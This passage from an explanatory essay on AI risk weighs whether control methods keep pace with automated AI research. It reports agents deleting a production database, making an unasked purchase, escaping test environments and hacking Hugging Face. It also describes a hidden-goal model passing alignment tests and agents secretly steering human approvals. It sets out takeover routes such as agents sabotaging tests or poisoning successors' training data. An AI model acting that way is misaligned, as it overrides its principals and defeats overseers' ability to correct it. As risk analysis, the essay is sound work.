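3. As researchers use up the easy ideas, they need still more help to keep up the new pace. Cotra's rough guess for the present is ten times.

Other estimates of the help needed differ widely. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that a fivefold speed-up of researchers' work would double overall progress. Anthropic had put the speed-up needed at roughly ten times the uplift it was then observing, which would be about fortyfold if its employees' estimate of a fourfold uplift was right.

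There is little direct evidence of so large a speed-up. Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12, which fits Cotra's figure well. But in May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey and found that the results gave little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of the survey's small sample and wording. Kwa (2026) starts from a more objective number. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors added eight times as much code a day as in 2021 to 2024. If the code was as good as before, standard economic models imply that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' output, though others at METR disagree.

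Experiments also leave it unclear how much AI speeds up software development. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers took 19% longer when they used AI. By February 2026, METR (2026) thought it likely that AI was helping developers more than before, but could not say by how much, because it had cut developers' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who took part, and its measurements of working time were unreliable for people who ran several agents at once.

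Anthropic has also tried to measure how much of its research AI does. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, says the company collected about 15,000 tasks from its work records for July 2026 and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 categories at the finest level. Claude studied how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated each kind on Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5. By August, Claude led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means that it does most of a task from a general request while people supervise. Claude did none of the measured categories entirely by itself. However, Claude was rating its own contribution, and its share of the work may differ from its share of the progress.

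Google DeepMind found no such change in its own progress. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026) reported that the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. A month later, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International) reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. His remark seems to conflict with the October report, but AI may have become more useful between the two, or he may have been counting help that does not make the index rise faster. Either way, Anthropic's figure can't be assumed to hold for the whole industry.

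### Why control may not speed up as much

Developers improve an AI system most quickly when they can score each attempt. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a review of research on self-improving systems, found that models can train themselves well on code and mathematics, where a program can check the answers, but that the training degrades without such a check. For instance, a model that judges its own answers can learn to exploit flaws in its own judging instead of giving better answers.

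Much of control is hard to test because developers want to know what a system will do in a rare situation, possibly one where it could get away with misbehaving, and an ordinary test may look nothing like that situation. Researchers deliberately trained one model, nicknamed "Hacker-Opus", to be misaligned, and standard alignment tests failed to tell it apart from models in normal use. A company that measured its progress with those tests could wrongly believe it had solved the problem.

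Some control work is easier to score. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, has planted failures of varying severity in records of real agents' work to see which ones Anthropic's and OpenAI's automatic monitors miss. Developers can use such a test to improve a monitor, much as they would improve a coding agent. Capability is also becoming harder to measure, as METR found when it asked models to design research. But a badly designed experiment usually gives disappointing results before long, while a hidden goal may have no visible effect until the system can act on it.

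Another reason is that some safety work has to be done in sequence. Cotra compares a tenfold uplift to giving each researcher ten days for every day that passes outside. Giving each researcher nine colleagues would achieve less, because a team of ten does not get ten times as much done as one person. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same speed-up by hiring, however many people it added.

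AI that thinks faster can speed up the reasoning in a series of experiments, but it can't shorten the observation periods. Suppose researchers want to see a control method work on four successive generations of models, observing each for six months. That takes two years, no matter how many researchers there are or how quickly they think. If AI allows a company to build four generations in one year, the company must either wait or build each generation before it has finished observing the previous one.

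Some steps in capability research also have to be done in order, since training a large model takes months and the next model builds on its results. But a company can use a model that scores well without knowing why it does, whereas a good score isn't enough reason to rely on a control method. How much this slows control research in practice is uncertain. Cotra's and Redwood Research's estimates cover only capability research.

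### Competition between developers

HLMI could arrive before the control methods because only one developer has to build it, whereas all the leading developers have to use the methods for control to be adequate. If five companies each expect to reach HLMI in 2033, with a standard deviation of five years and independent dates, the first would reach it, on average, nearly six years earlier. If the same companies each expected to have control methods in place by 2038, with the same spread, the last would be ready, on average, nearly six years after that. Real companies copy one another's ideas, so their dates are closer together than this, but extra competitors still tend to widen the gap between the first HLMI and the last company's control methods.

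Competition also affects what each company does. In September 2026, The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* described videos in which current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind said the companies celebrate people who build new models more than people who urge caution. Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe, who works on alignment at OpenAI, said the leading companies were "racing each other, kind of blindfolded". A safety nonprofit collected the videos from people willing to speak publicly, so the speakers do not represent all employees.

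The heads of the companies share some of this concern. In the same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly agreed. Both companies still launched new models that month, although OpenAI held back a more powerful one.

Geoffrey Irving, who took part in the video project, thinks that the companies exaggerate how much they depend on one another, and that people doing something very dangerous should simply slow down. A company that slowed down would immediately reduce the danger from its own systems. How much it would delay HLMI, if at all, depends on how far behind its competitors are. If the leading company stops when it is six months ahead of the next one, it may delay HLMI by only six months.

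### Handing research over to AI agents

A company in a hurry has more reason to take people out of its research as it nears full automation, because each further step speeds up the work more. Anthropic reports that Claude spends about 80% of its working sessions waiting for a person. In a 100-minute session, the model would work for 20 minutes and wait for 80. Halving the wait would cut the session to 60 minutes, making it about 1.7 times as fast. Removing the rest of the wait would cut it to 20 minutes, making it three times as fast again.

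Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, use the word "handoff" for the gradual transfer of all AI research and development to AI agents. The researchers, who work at Apollo Research, divide it into three parts:

| What companies hand over | Examples | How far it had gone by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Doing the work | Writing research code, preparing training data | Claude wrote over 90% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase. OpenAI's research organisation used 5.7 days of agent work for each day of human work. |
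| Reviewing the work | Watching agents for harmful actions, checking their plans and results | AI monitors did most of the checking, and people saw only a small selection of cases. |
| Making decisions | Choosing research questions, approving a large training run or a release | People still set the overall direction and made the most important decisions. |

At Anthropic, AI monitors flag about 100,000 records of agents' work each week for closer review, and people read about 50 of them. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that there are 50 to 100 million records a week in total, so people read at most about one in a million.

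A good filter should leave people with few cases, so these numbers alone do not prove that review is failing. Anthropic also has a system that checks agents' actions before they happen, and IT之家 reports that it stops about one in 47,000. Testers have planted faults to see whether the monitors catch them, but nobody has published a comparable test of the human reviewers. An emergency could also overwhelm the reviewers. If an incident produced 5,000 urgent cases and they still read 50 a week, they would need almost two years to finish, though a company would presumably bring in more staff.

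Pistillo and colleagues worry most about agents making decisions. An agent that decides which experiments to run could steer a company towards models that are harder to monitor, or approve safety research that leads nowhere. Claude's 26% share does not show that agents increasingly make important decisions, including safety assessments, although Pistillo and colleagues treat it as a sign that they do. An agent can lead a task while a person approves the result, and Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that people still make the decisions with the most serious consequences. A recent Anthropic project, in which agents designed every experiment and people only chose the direction, is better evidence.

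Requiring a person to approve each decision may not be enough either. In one trial, people chose the option that their AI agent was secretly promoting 86% of the time. How much the agent influenced them depends on what they would have chosen alone, but the result shows why formal approval is weak evidence of human judgement.

Handoff could lead to what Pistillo and colleagues call a misalignment cycle, in which a misaligned agent helps build the next model. The agent might tamper with the training data so that the new model has similar goals, or sabotage the tests that would reveal them. The company then gives the new model even more of its research work, and each generation is more capable than the last. The cycle could occur without HLMI or an intelligence explosion if agents do enough of the research with too little checking.

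The cycle is a hypothesis about how known weaknesses could combine. Agents have already broken out of test environments and hacked other organisations, so they can get past safeguards. Passing a goal on to a successor without anyone noticing is considerably harder. But if the cycle did occur, it would break an assumption of the two-date model, because adequate control methods could become inadequate without anyone knowing. Pistillo and colleagues report that the leading companies expect to complete the handoff between 2027 and 2028, well before either median in the example.

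### What researchers think of the danger

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, a year before METR's assessment. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously done so, nine were academics, and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or for nonprofits. Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks.

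In 17 interviews, people raised what the study calls "adaptation lag", the fear that AI will develop faster than people can understand or control it. This is close to the scenario in which HLMI arrives before the control methods, but it also includes laws and institutions that lag behind. Eighteen interviewees said automated research would make other AI risks worse. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could repeatedly improve itself, but 16 gave technical reasons to doubt that growth would be explosive. They most often mentioned computing power as a constraint.

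Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company researchers attributed the difference to their first-hand experience of rapid progress. Sceptics pointed out that companies have investors to impress, and that people who believe in fast progress are more likely to join them. METR's findings now support the company researchers' view of how fast progress is, though not necessarily their view of how far it will go.

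The interviews are more useful for the reasons people gave than for the figure of 20 out of 25, which does not show what AI researchers in general believe. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, many because they had published on the subject or attended related workshops, and found ten of the 25 interviewees through recommendations and personal contacts.

*Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022) looked at how capability and control might interact. It divided the future of AI into 14 dimensions, including the speed of takeoff, the degree of competition, and the quality of technical and institutional control. Each dimension had three or four possible conditions, such as a fast or a moderate takeoff. Experts from the public and private sectors rated the likelihood and impact of 47 conditions.

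Choosing one condition from each dimension gives about 15 million possible futures, too many to consider separately. The researchers instead compared the conditions in pairs, removed combinations that contradicted each other, and averaged the ratings of the rest. They then built a smaller number of scenarios from groups of compatible pairs. The experts were confident that the future would contain many interacting AI systems and less certain about a single powerful agent. They were also increasingly concerned about alignment failures and influence-seeking systems.

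The method allows for the possibility that the speed of progress, competition and control depend on one another, but averages cannot show how strong the dependence is. If experts rate a fast takeoff at 40% and weak control at 50%, the average is 45% whether a fast takeoff makes weak control certain or has no effect on it. In the two-date example, a difference in dependence changed the answer from 76% to 94%. The ratings also date from 2022, before AI agents did much research.

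### Would control keep pace by itself?

Some people expect the market to solve the control problem, because customers will not pay for an agent that ignores their instructions or deletes their files. They argue that mistakes become more expensive as agents become more powerful, so companies' investment in control should grow along with capability. Kapoor and Narayanan similarly say that deploying AI without enough oversight is bad for business.

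This is partly true. Following instructions makes agents both safer and easier to sell, and agents could not finish tasks that take a person a day if they regularly lost track of their instructions. Companies also respond to visible failures. After its agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI monitored its training much more closely and paused some of its work.

But keeping pace with capability is not enough if control starts behind. In the two-date example, a commercial link between capability and control would raise the correlation between the two dates. That would make control more likely to arrive after HLMI, unless the link also brought the control date forward.

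Customers also reward only the kind of control they can see. A system that behaves well in every ordinary task is an excellent product, even if it would resist correction in a situation no customer has encountered. A system that hid its goals would therefore be easy to sell for a time.

The most capable systems may have no outside customers. Of the 20 people who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected companies to keep to themselves any models that can do AI research, and only a fifth expected a public release. The users would then be the company's own researchers, who want quick results, and a competitor may be only a few months behind.

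A company also bears only part of the cost of a very large accident, because it can lose at most its own value. Suppose a company worth $500 billion would gain $10 billion by finishing a model early, with a 1% chance of an accident that costs the world $20 trillion. The company's expected loss is $5 billion, so going ahead is profitable, even though the expected loss to the world is $200 billion. Companies therefore have a financial reason to prevent accidents they could survive, but too little reason to prevent the largest ones.

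### Could AI finish the safety work in time?

A more promising reply to the scenario is that AI will also speed up work on control. Whether this helps enough depends on when the speed-up starts and how large it is. In the example, control needs twelve years of work at the present pace and HLMI is seven years away. If AI made safety research five times as fast after five years, the methods would be ready in 6.4 years, before HLMI. If the speed-up started a year later, they would take 7.2 years, which is just too late. A threefold speed-up after five years would also be too late, at 7.3 years. If two years of the remaining work consisted of waiting and watching, which AI could not shorten, the methods would take eight years even with a fivefold speed-up after year five.

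The start date depends partly on whether people can check the results. AI can already help with control work that is easy to check, such as finding weaknesses in a barrier or a monitor, but an AI's argument that its own successor is safe is much harder to rely on. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* reports that automated researchers write fluent papers whose claims are hard to check. If people must check such work themselves, their reading speed limits the gain.

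The size of the speed-up depends on how companies divide their resources. Anthropic has begun to publish how it allocates its computing power, but cautions that safety research usually needs much less of it than training a leading model, so a small share does not necessarily mean that little safety research is being done. METR had planned to verify how much of Anthropic's computing power goes to safety, but Pistillo and colleagues report that METR carried out its assessment without doing so.

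## What would follow, and how likely is it?

If HLMI arrives before the methods to control it are ready, people could be lucky and suffer no lasting harm, or the result could be anything from a damaging accident to human extinction. At least half of the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 put the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power at 5% or more. In February 2026, the median estimate among safety leaders was a 25% chance of such an outcome this century, from any cause. Nobody can check these figures against experience, and they depend heavily on who answers and how the question is worded.

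### What has to go wrong

Late control methods lead to catastrophe only if several other things also go wrong. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) summarises a group's work mapping these steps in 2021 and 2022. The group started with a diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah of the main disagreements about AI risk, reviewed the literature and consulted experts. It then built a first software version of the map, in which users can enter their own probabilities. HLMI is at the centre of the map, between the technologies that might lead to it and the catastrophes that might follow.

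For the world to end up with misaligned HLMI, three conditions must hold:

1. HLMI arises at all.
2. People cannot correct it as they go.
3. Nobody finds a way to align it before it arrives, or before some earlier point of no return.

The second and third conditions give people two chances to avoid trouble, and they need to succeed at only one. People can easily correct a system as they go if it accepts correction. If it resists, they are less likely to succeed when it hides its goals or when AI is improving quickly. People could also avoid trouble if nearly human-level AI advanced safety research more than capability.

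If HLMI is aligned in advance, safety doesn't depend on catching faults later, so the speed of progress after HLMI matters less. But the alignment has to work the first time. The MTAIR group found this condition particularly hard to model because nobody knows how much difference any line of safety research will make.

### One project far ahead of the rest

Misaligned HLMI could cause a catastrophe by gaining what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that nobody can stop it. In the MTAIR model, a "project" holds this advantage. A project could be a company team, a state laboratory, an army or a criminal group, together with its AI systems, or a coalition of these. A catastrophe follows if the leading project can gain the advantage, tries to, and has aims that conflict with humanity's interests.

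Those aims may come from the AI or from the people who direct it. Even a perfectly obedient HLMI could take part in a catastrophe if its owners wanted to rule the world and treated everyone else badly. The group calls this existential misuse, and better alignment does not help prevent it.

It is very uncertain how large a lead a project would need. As an upper limit, the group considered a project that outgrows the rest of the world until it produces more than half of all economic output, without deceiving or attacking anyone. Suppose a project starts with 1% of world output and doubles every year, while everyone else grows by 3% a year. It would pass half of world output after about seven years, or about two if it grew tenfold every year. Competitors six months behind would be growing just as fast long before then, so a takeover by growth alone looks unlikely.

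Historical examples suggest that an AI may be able to take control with much less than half the economy. Napoleon built up his Grande Armée while he was taking over Europe, not beforehand, and politicians have gained control of whole countries without owning that much. An AI that was very good at persuasion or hacking might do something similar. Governments, laws and rival AI systems could all hinder it, and how well they did so would matter as much as the size of its lead.

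### Many systems and nobody in charge

A catastrophe is also possible if no project dominates. The MTAIR group uses "loss of control" only for these cases, a narrower meaning than usual, and describes three of them.

In a slow-rolling catastrophe, many AI systems pursue measurable stand-ins for what people want. Systems that run companies, for example, might raise reported profits and customer ratings while the things those numbers were supposed to measure get worse. No single disaster occurs, but people gradually lose the ability to change course because the systems that would have to carry out the change are pursuing the wrong targets.

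A correlated automation failure happens suddenly. The AI systems seek influence for themselves, and at some point they together take power from people, though they may go on competing with one another. Both outcomes require a society that depends on AI. A society that could manage without AI might switch the systems off and recover.

The group calls the third outcome "extreme Moloch", after an essay that uses the god Moloch as an image of destructive competition. Competition between the owners of these systems could destroy most of what they value, even if every system does exactly what its owner wants. For instance, two countries might each hand over their military decisions to obedient machines because the other side's machines react too quickly for human generals. A treaty might help, but better training and other control methods would not prevent this outcome. They might even make it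 more likely, since an owner who trusts a machine has less reason to hold it back.

| Outcome | Does one project dominate? | Is the AI misaligned? | Must society depend on AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover by misaligned AI | Yes | Yes | No |
| Existential misuse | Yes | No, but its owners' aims are harmful | No |
| Slow-rolling catastrophe | No | Yes | Probably |
| Correlated automation failure | No | Yes, and it seeks influence | Probably |
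| Extreme Moloch | No | Not necessarily | No |

The map leaves out some of the more hopeful possibilities, such as people recovering from a loss of control or aligned systems holding misaligned ones in check. Its outcomes are also more clear-cut than real events would be. For example, a misaligned system might gain great influence in one country and none in another.

### Which losses of control are recoverable?

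Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) deal with recovery directly in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, written at Apollo Research. They distinguish three degrees of loss of control by how much harm an event does and how hard it is to interrupt:

- A deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to contain. In one case, a coding system deleted a company's entire production database after being told not to change anything. In another, an OpenAI agent whose user had asked it to find the cheapest option went ahead and bought it.
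- A bounded loss of control does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. In one published scenario, an AI locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and hospitals and ports slow to a crawl. People eventually take the systems offline, and recovery is slow.
- A strict loss of control is as severe as possible and permanent. Human extinction is the main example.

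People recover easily from the first kind and with difficulty from the second, but they cannot recover from the third. Stix and colleagues set the line between deviations and bounded losses at about $1.4 billion of damage in today's money, a figure they took from the American government's 2011 assessment of national risks. By that standard, the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was a deviation unless it caused far more damage than anyone has reported.

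The team read 130 works on the dangers of AI and found 40 scenarios that fit at least one of four official definitions of loss of control. Only 12 were concrete enough for a rough estimate of the economic cost. Of these, eight were bounded, four ended in extinction, and none was a mere deviation. The estimates ranged from $30 billion to $550 trillion. The proportions are little evidence of which outcome is more likely, because extinction is unusually easy to price and the count excludes vaguer disasters.

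The method also can't capture a harm that is mild but permanent because, for want of better data, the team used the same cost estimate to measure both the severity of a scenario and its persistence. If people lived comfortably under machines that they could never again overrule, the economic cost might be zero, yet nobody could undo the change. Stix and colleagues left human disempowerment out of their study because it is so uncertain. The slow-rolling catastrophe therefore has no clear place on their scale, although the surveys of AI researchers count permanent and severe disempowerment together with extinction.

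The degrees are also not always distinct. A contained incident may be an early sign of something worse, and a bounded loss may grow into a strict one. Stix and colleagues call loss of control a "creeping problem", since it may be hard to say when people lost control, especially before any damage appears. A society that could recover at one point may be too dependent on its machines to recover ten years later.

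Stix and colleagues think it highly unlikely that society will never face a serious threat of this kind. Companies and governments have strong reasons to give capable AI access to important systems. Misalignment could then set off a loss of control, but so could an ordinary malfunction, which may happen even if researchers solve alignment. The team gives no probabilities, but even a risk of 1% a year would add up to a 50% chance of at least one such threat after 69 years. Emergency plans and safeguards could still keep a threat from becoming a catastrophe.

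### Multiplying six premises

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith made the best-known attempt to estimate the probability of such a chain of events, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). Carlsmith considered AI systems that can make plans, understand the world well enough to see how to gain power, and outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as hacking, research and persuasion. This is a lower bar than HLMI and close to the definition Muehlhauser recommended for studying loss of control. Carlsmith then gave a probability for each of six premises, assuming the earlier ones were true.

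| Premise | Probability, given the earlier ones | Probability of all so far |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070, people can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use do seek power, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
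| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The result is about 5% by 2070. In May 2022, Carlsmith raised the estimate to more than 10%.

A chain like this shows where people disagree. Someone who thinks safe systems will be nearly as easy to build as dangerous ones can lower the third number and leave the others unchanged. It also shows that a high estimate requires having little doubt about any step. For an even chance of catastrophe, the six probabilities would have to be something like 95%, 95%, 85%, 90%, 80% and 95%.

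The arithmetic is correct, but the answer is less reliable than it looks, partly because small changes to the numbers compound. If every number were ten percentage points higher, with the last at 100%, the result would be 13%. If every number were ten points lower, it would be 1.6%. Few people could be confident that their judgement of such questions is accurate to within ten points.

The steps are also linked. Suppose AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control, and each of three steps towards catastrophe has an 80% chance if it is hard and a 20% chance if it is easy. Each step then has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying three of those gives 12.5%. The right answer is 26%, because the chance of all three steps is 51.2% if control is hard and 0.8% if it is easy, and 26% is the average. Carlsmith's method allows for this, because each probability assumes that the earlier premises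 are true. But it is hard to imagine fully what the world would be like by the fifth step. Someone who assumes that AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage should think very differently about what such systems can do next.

Splitting an argument into more steps can also lower the final probability, because people rarely give 99% to any claim about the future. Ten steps at 90% each multiply to only 35%, even if the whole story, told in one piece, would have seemed very likely. People make the opposite mistake just as often, when they find a detailed story convincing because it is vivid. Multiplying the probabilities reminds them that every part of the story has to come true.

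Finally, the chain covers only one route, and only up to 2070. It leaves out existential misuse and extreme Moloch, neither of which requires an AI to seek power against its owner's wishes. The total risk from AI is therefore higher than the result for this route, unless the other routes are impossible.

The first number now looks too low, since most forecasts from 2026 put the arrival of machines of roughly this kind well before 2070. If the first premise were certain and the other five numbers stayed the same, the estimate would rise from 5.1% to 7.9%.

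### What people estimate

Most estimates are probabilities that respondents name directly rather than derive from a chain of premises, and the questions differ more than the headlines suggest. Grace and colleagues used four versions of the question in the 2023 survey. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports the opinions of people who took the AI 2025 survey, and Metaculus hosts a question from the same survey. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a poll of the audience at Harvard University. The poll reused one of the 2023 questions with a small change.

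| Who answered | What they estimated | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2,704 AI researchers, 2023 | The chance that HLMI, assuming it exists, is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" for humanity in the long run | Median 5%, mean 9% |
| 1,321 of them | The chance that "future AI advances" cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| 655 of them | The same, within the next 100 years | Median 5%, mean 14.4% |
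| 661 of them | The chance that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causes it | Median 10%, mean 19.4% |
| AI 2025 survey respondents, around the end of 2024 | The chance of "extremely bad" outcomes from HLMI | Over 10% from three-quarters of them |
| 29 forecasters on Metaculus | The chance that HLMI is "extremely negative for humanity in the long run" | 59.6% |
| 59 safety leaders, February 2026 | The chance of extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |
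| Harvard audience, before the event | Almost the same as the second row | Median 40–60%, mean 50.5% |

In the 2023 survey, between 37.8% and 51.4% of the researchers, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. This range is widely quoted. The lowest figure comes from the question about the overall value of HLMI, which offered both good and bad outcomes. The three questions that mentioned only extinction or disempowerment gave figures of at least 41.2%.

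In the table, the median probability given for extinction through an inability to control AI is twice the median for extinction from advances in AI generally. One person couldn't consistently give both answers, because the first outcome is included in the second and can't be more likely. But each respondent saw only one version of the question, and the description of a particular danger seems to have made it easier to imagine. Adding a time limit of 100 years hardly changed the answers.

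The means are well above the medians because a minority gave very high numbers. On the question about the value of HLMI, one respondent in ten gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 25% chance. But about 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Most of the pessimists gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance. The common division of AI researchers into optimists and pessimists therefore hides how unsure most of them are.

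The safety leaders' question is the broadest in the table. It doesn't mention AI, so an answer could include nuclear war or an engineered disease. The middle half of their answers ran from 14% to 50%, and nine of the 59 gave 70% or more. They also understood the question in different ways. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which might not be a bad future. Another would not call a future disempowerment if human preferences still had a large influence on it.

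Much of the difference between the groups comes from who chose to take part. Before the event began, the Harvard audience gave a median ten times that of the AI researchers on nearly the same question. People who attend an evening about existential risk are more worried than most, and the safety leaders and the AI 2025 respondents are also unusually interested in the subject. The researchers surveyed in 2023 are the least self-selected group, but their answers are three years old.

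### The warnings of autumn 2026

In September 2026, several people who build AI or study its safety publicly gave their own estimates. According to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), this began when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Coxon had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic. Colleagues at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with warnings.

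Paul Christiano, one of the most prominent of them, now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible and catastrophic loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*, in Tom's Hardware, gives an Anthropic safety researcher's estimate for the next ten years. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave at least a 10% chance that AI could lead to human extinction, which he called "ridiculously high" (The Jerusalem Post). Irving's estimate of roughly even odds is much higher than either.

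These people know more than outsiders do about unreleased models, and it is hard to see what Coxon gained by resigning. But the first warning prompted many of the others, so they are not independent. Researchers who see little danger also had less reason to write anything. The statements cover different events and periods. A 10% chance of extinction within ten years is far more alarming than a 10% chance at any time. Christiano gave no number and spoke of lost control, which people might survive.

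Opinion among researchers in general may have moved in the same direction. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported on 7 November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, about 35% said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 38% preferred faster progress. The questions differed, so wording may explain part of the increase. Wanting to slow down also doesn't show how large a person thinks the risk is, since someone who sees a 2% chance of extinction may want to stop, while someone who sees a 20% chance may think stopping is impossible.

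### The case against the estimates

Critics of the 2023 survey, including Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, object to its questions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* presents the argument that asking researchers for the probability of extinction promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat. A respondent who had never considered extinction has to write down some number, and 5% may mean little more than "unlikely". One question also told respondents to assume that HLMI will exist, which not every researcher believes.

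Other research shows that this objection is serious. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was asked. Estimates were much lower when people first saw the odds of other rare events. The effect is probably smaller for AI researchers, who are more used to numbers, but nobody has tested it on them. Grace and colleagues also doubt it would be as large, partly because respondents who had thought more about AI risk gave higher estimates.

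In summer 2024, a team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries to name their own worries about AI, to avoid suggesting an answer. The team tried sorting the replies automatically but ended up coding them by hand (Responsible AI UK, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*). *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 3% named existential risk as their greatest worry. It concludes that AI researchers are much more "normal" than the public debate suggests, and that policymakers should deal with harms that already concern the public instead of speculating about future ones. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 54% of the researchers saw more benefits than risks in AI, while only 9% saw more risks than benefits.

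The 3% and the 5% measure different things, so they don't contradict each other. A researcher may think AI has a 5% chance of ending humanity and still worry most about false information, which is already spreading. In the 2023 survey, 86% of researchers thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. The London result is good evidence that few researchers think of extinction first, but weak evidence that the risk is small, because the number of people who name a danger first doesn't measure how likely it is. The replies also predate the first reasoning models, so they are too old to show what researchers think after the events of 2026.

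Critics and believers each suspect that the other side doesn't understand the subject. In the 2023 survey, about 55% of researchers said that people's concerns about future AI risks were almost entirely or largely due to misunderstandings of AI research. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) looked for gaps in critics' knowledge. "P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe.

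Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts about their beliefs and how well they knew certain concepts. Sixty-three percent had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the theory that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. This theory underlies Bostrom's paperclip example. The experts who knew least about such concepts were also the least concerned about catastrophe. The respondents' answers fell into two broad groups. Some saw AI as a tool that people can control, and tended to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated and that people can always switch off an AI that behaves badly. Others saw future AI as an agent that might develop drives of its own.

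The survey can't show that learning more makes people worry more. People who already find the danger plausible are more likely to read about it, and people who find the first argument weak have no reason to learn the terms for the rest. Some of the pattern also comes from the choice of respondents. About ten of them were safety researchers, mostly from a single fellowship, who knew the terms and were worried. They knew slightly less than the other respondents about ordinary machine learning. Only 10% of the people invited replied.

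The survey suggests that more than a small group takes the risk seriously. Seventy-seven percent of Field's respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, although 43% thought that people generally overstate them. Of the researchers surveyed in 2023, 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, and 54% called alignment a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. But most did not think alignment was more valuable to work on at the time than other problems in AI.

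### Does an earlier arrival mean a higher risk?

The evidence that an earlier HLMI would be more dangerous is weak and consists entirely of opinions. The theory is clearer. In the MTAIR model, faster progress leaves people less time to notice and correct misbehaviour, which makes misalignment more likely.

The most direct evidence comes from the safety leaders, who estimated both when AI could automate over 90% of roles and the probability of extinction or disempowerment. Those who expected such AI earlier tended to see more risk, but the correlation was weak (−0.25). Differences in dates account for only about 6% of the differences in estimated risk, and in a group of 59 people a correlation of that size could be due to chance.

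Part of the link may come from the question's deadline of 2100. Suppose HLMI brings a 0.5% risk of catastrophe every year, whenever it arrives. If it arrives in 2033, the risk by 2100 is about 28%. If it arrives in 2060, the risk is about 18%. A person who believed this would give a higher risk by 2100 for an earlier arrival without thinking that an early HLMI is more dangerous than a late one.

Comparing groups shows a stronger link between earlier dates and higher risk, but it is weaker evidence that one belief causes the other. The AI researchers surveyed in 2023 expected HLMI in 2047 and gave a median risk of 5% or 10%, while the safety leaders expected their milestone in 2033 and gave 25%. But people who worry about AI are more likely to become safety leaders, and they may also pay more attention to evidence of fast progress, so the groups could differ in both beliefs even if neither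 causes the other.

Changes between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, however, suggest that researchers do not believe an earlier arrival is much more dangerous. The expected date of HLMI moved 13 years closer, but the average probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the answers to the questions about extinction hardly changed. Researchers were also divided about speed, with slightly more hoping for faster progress than for slower.

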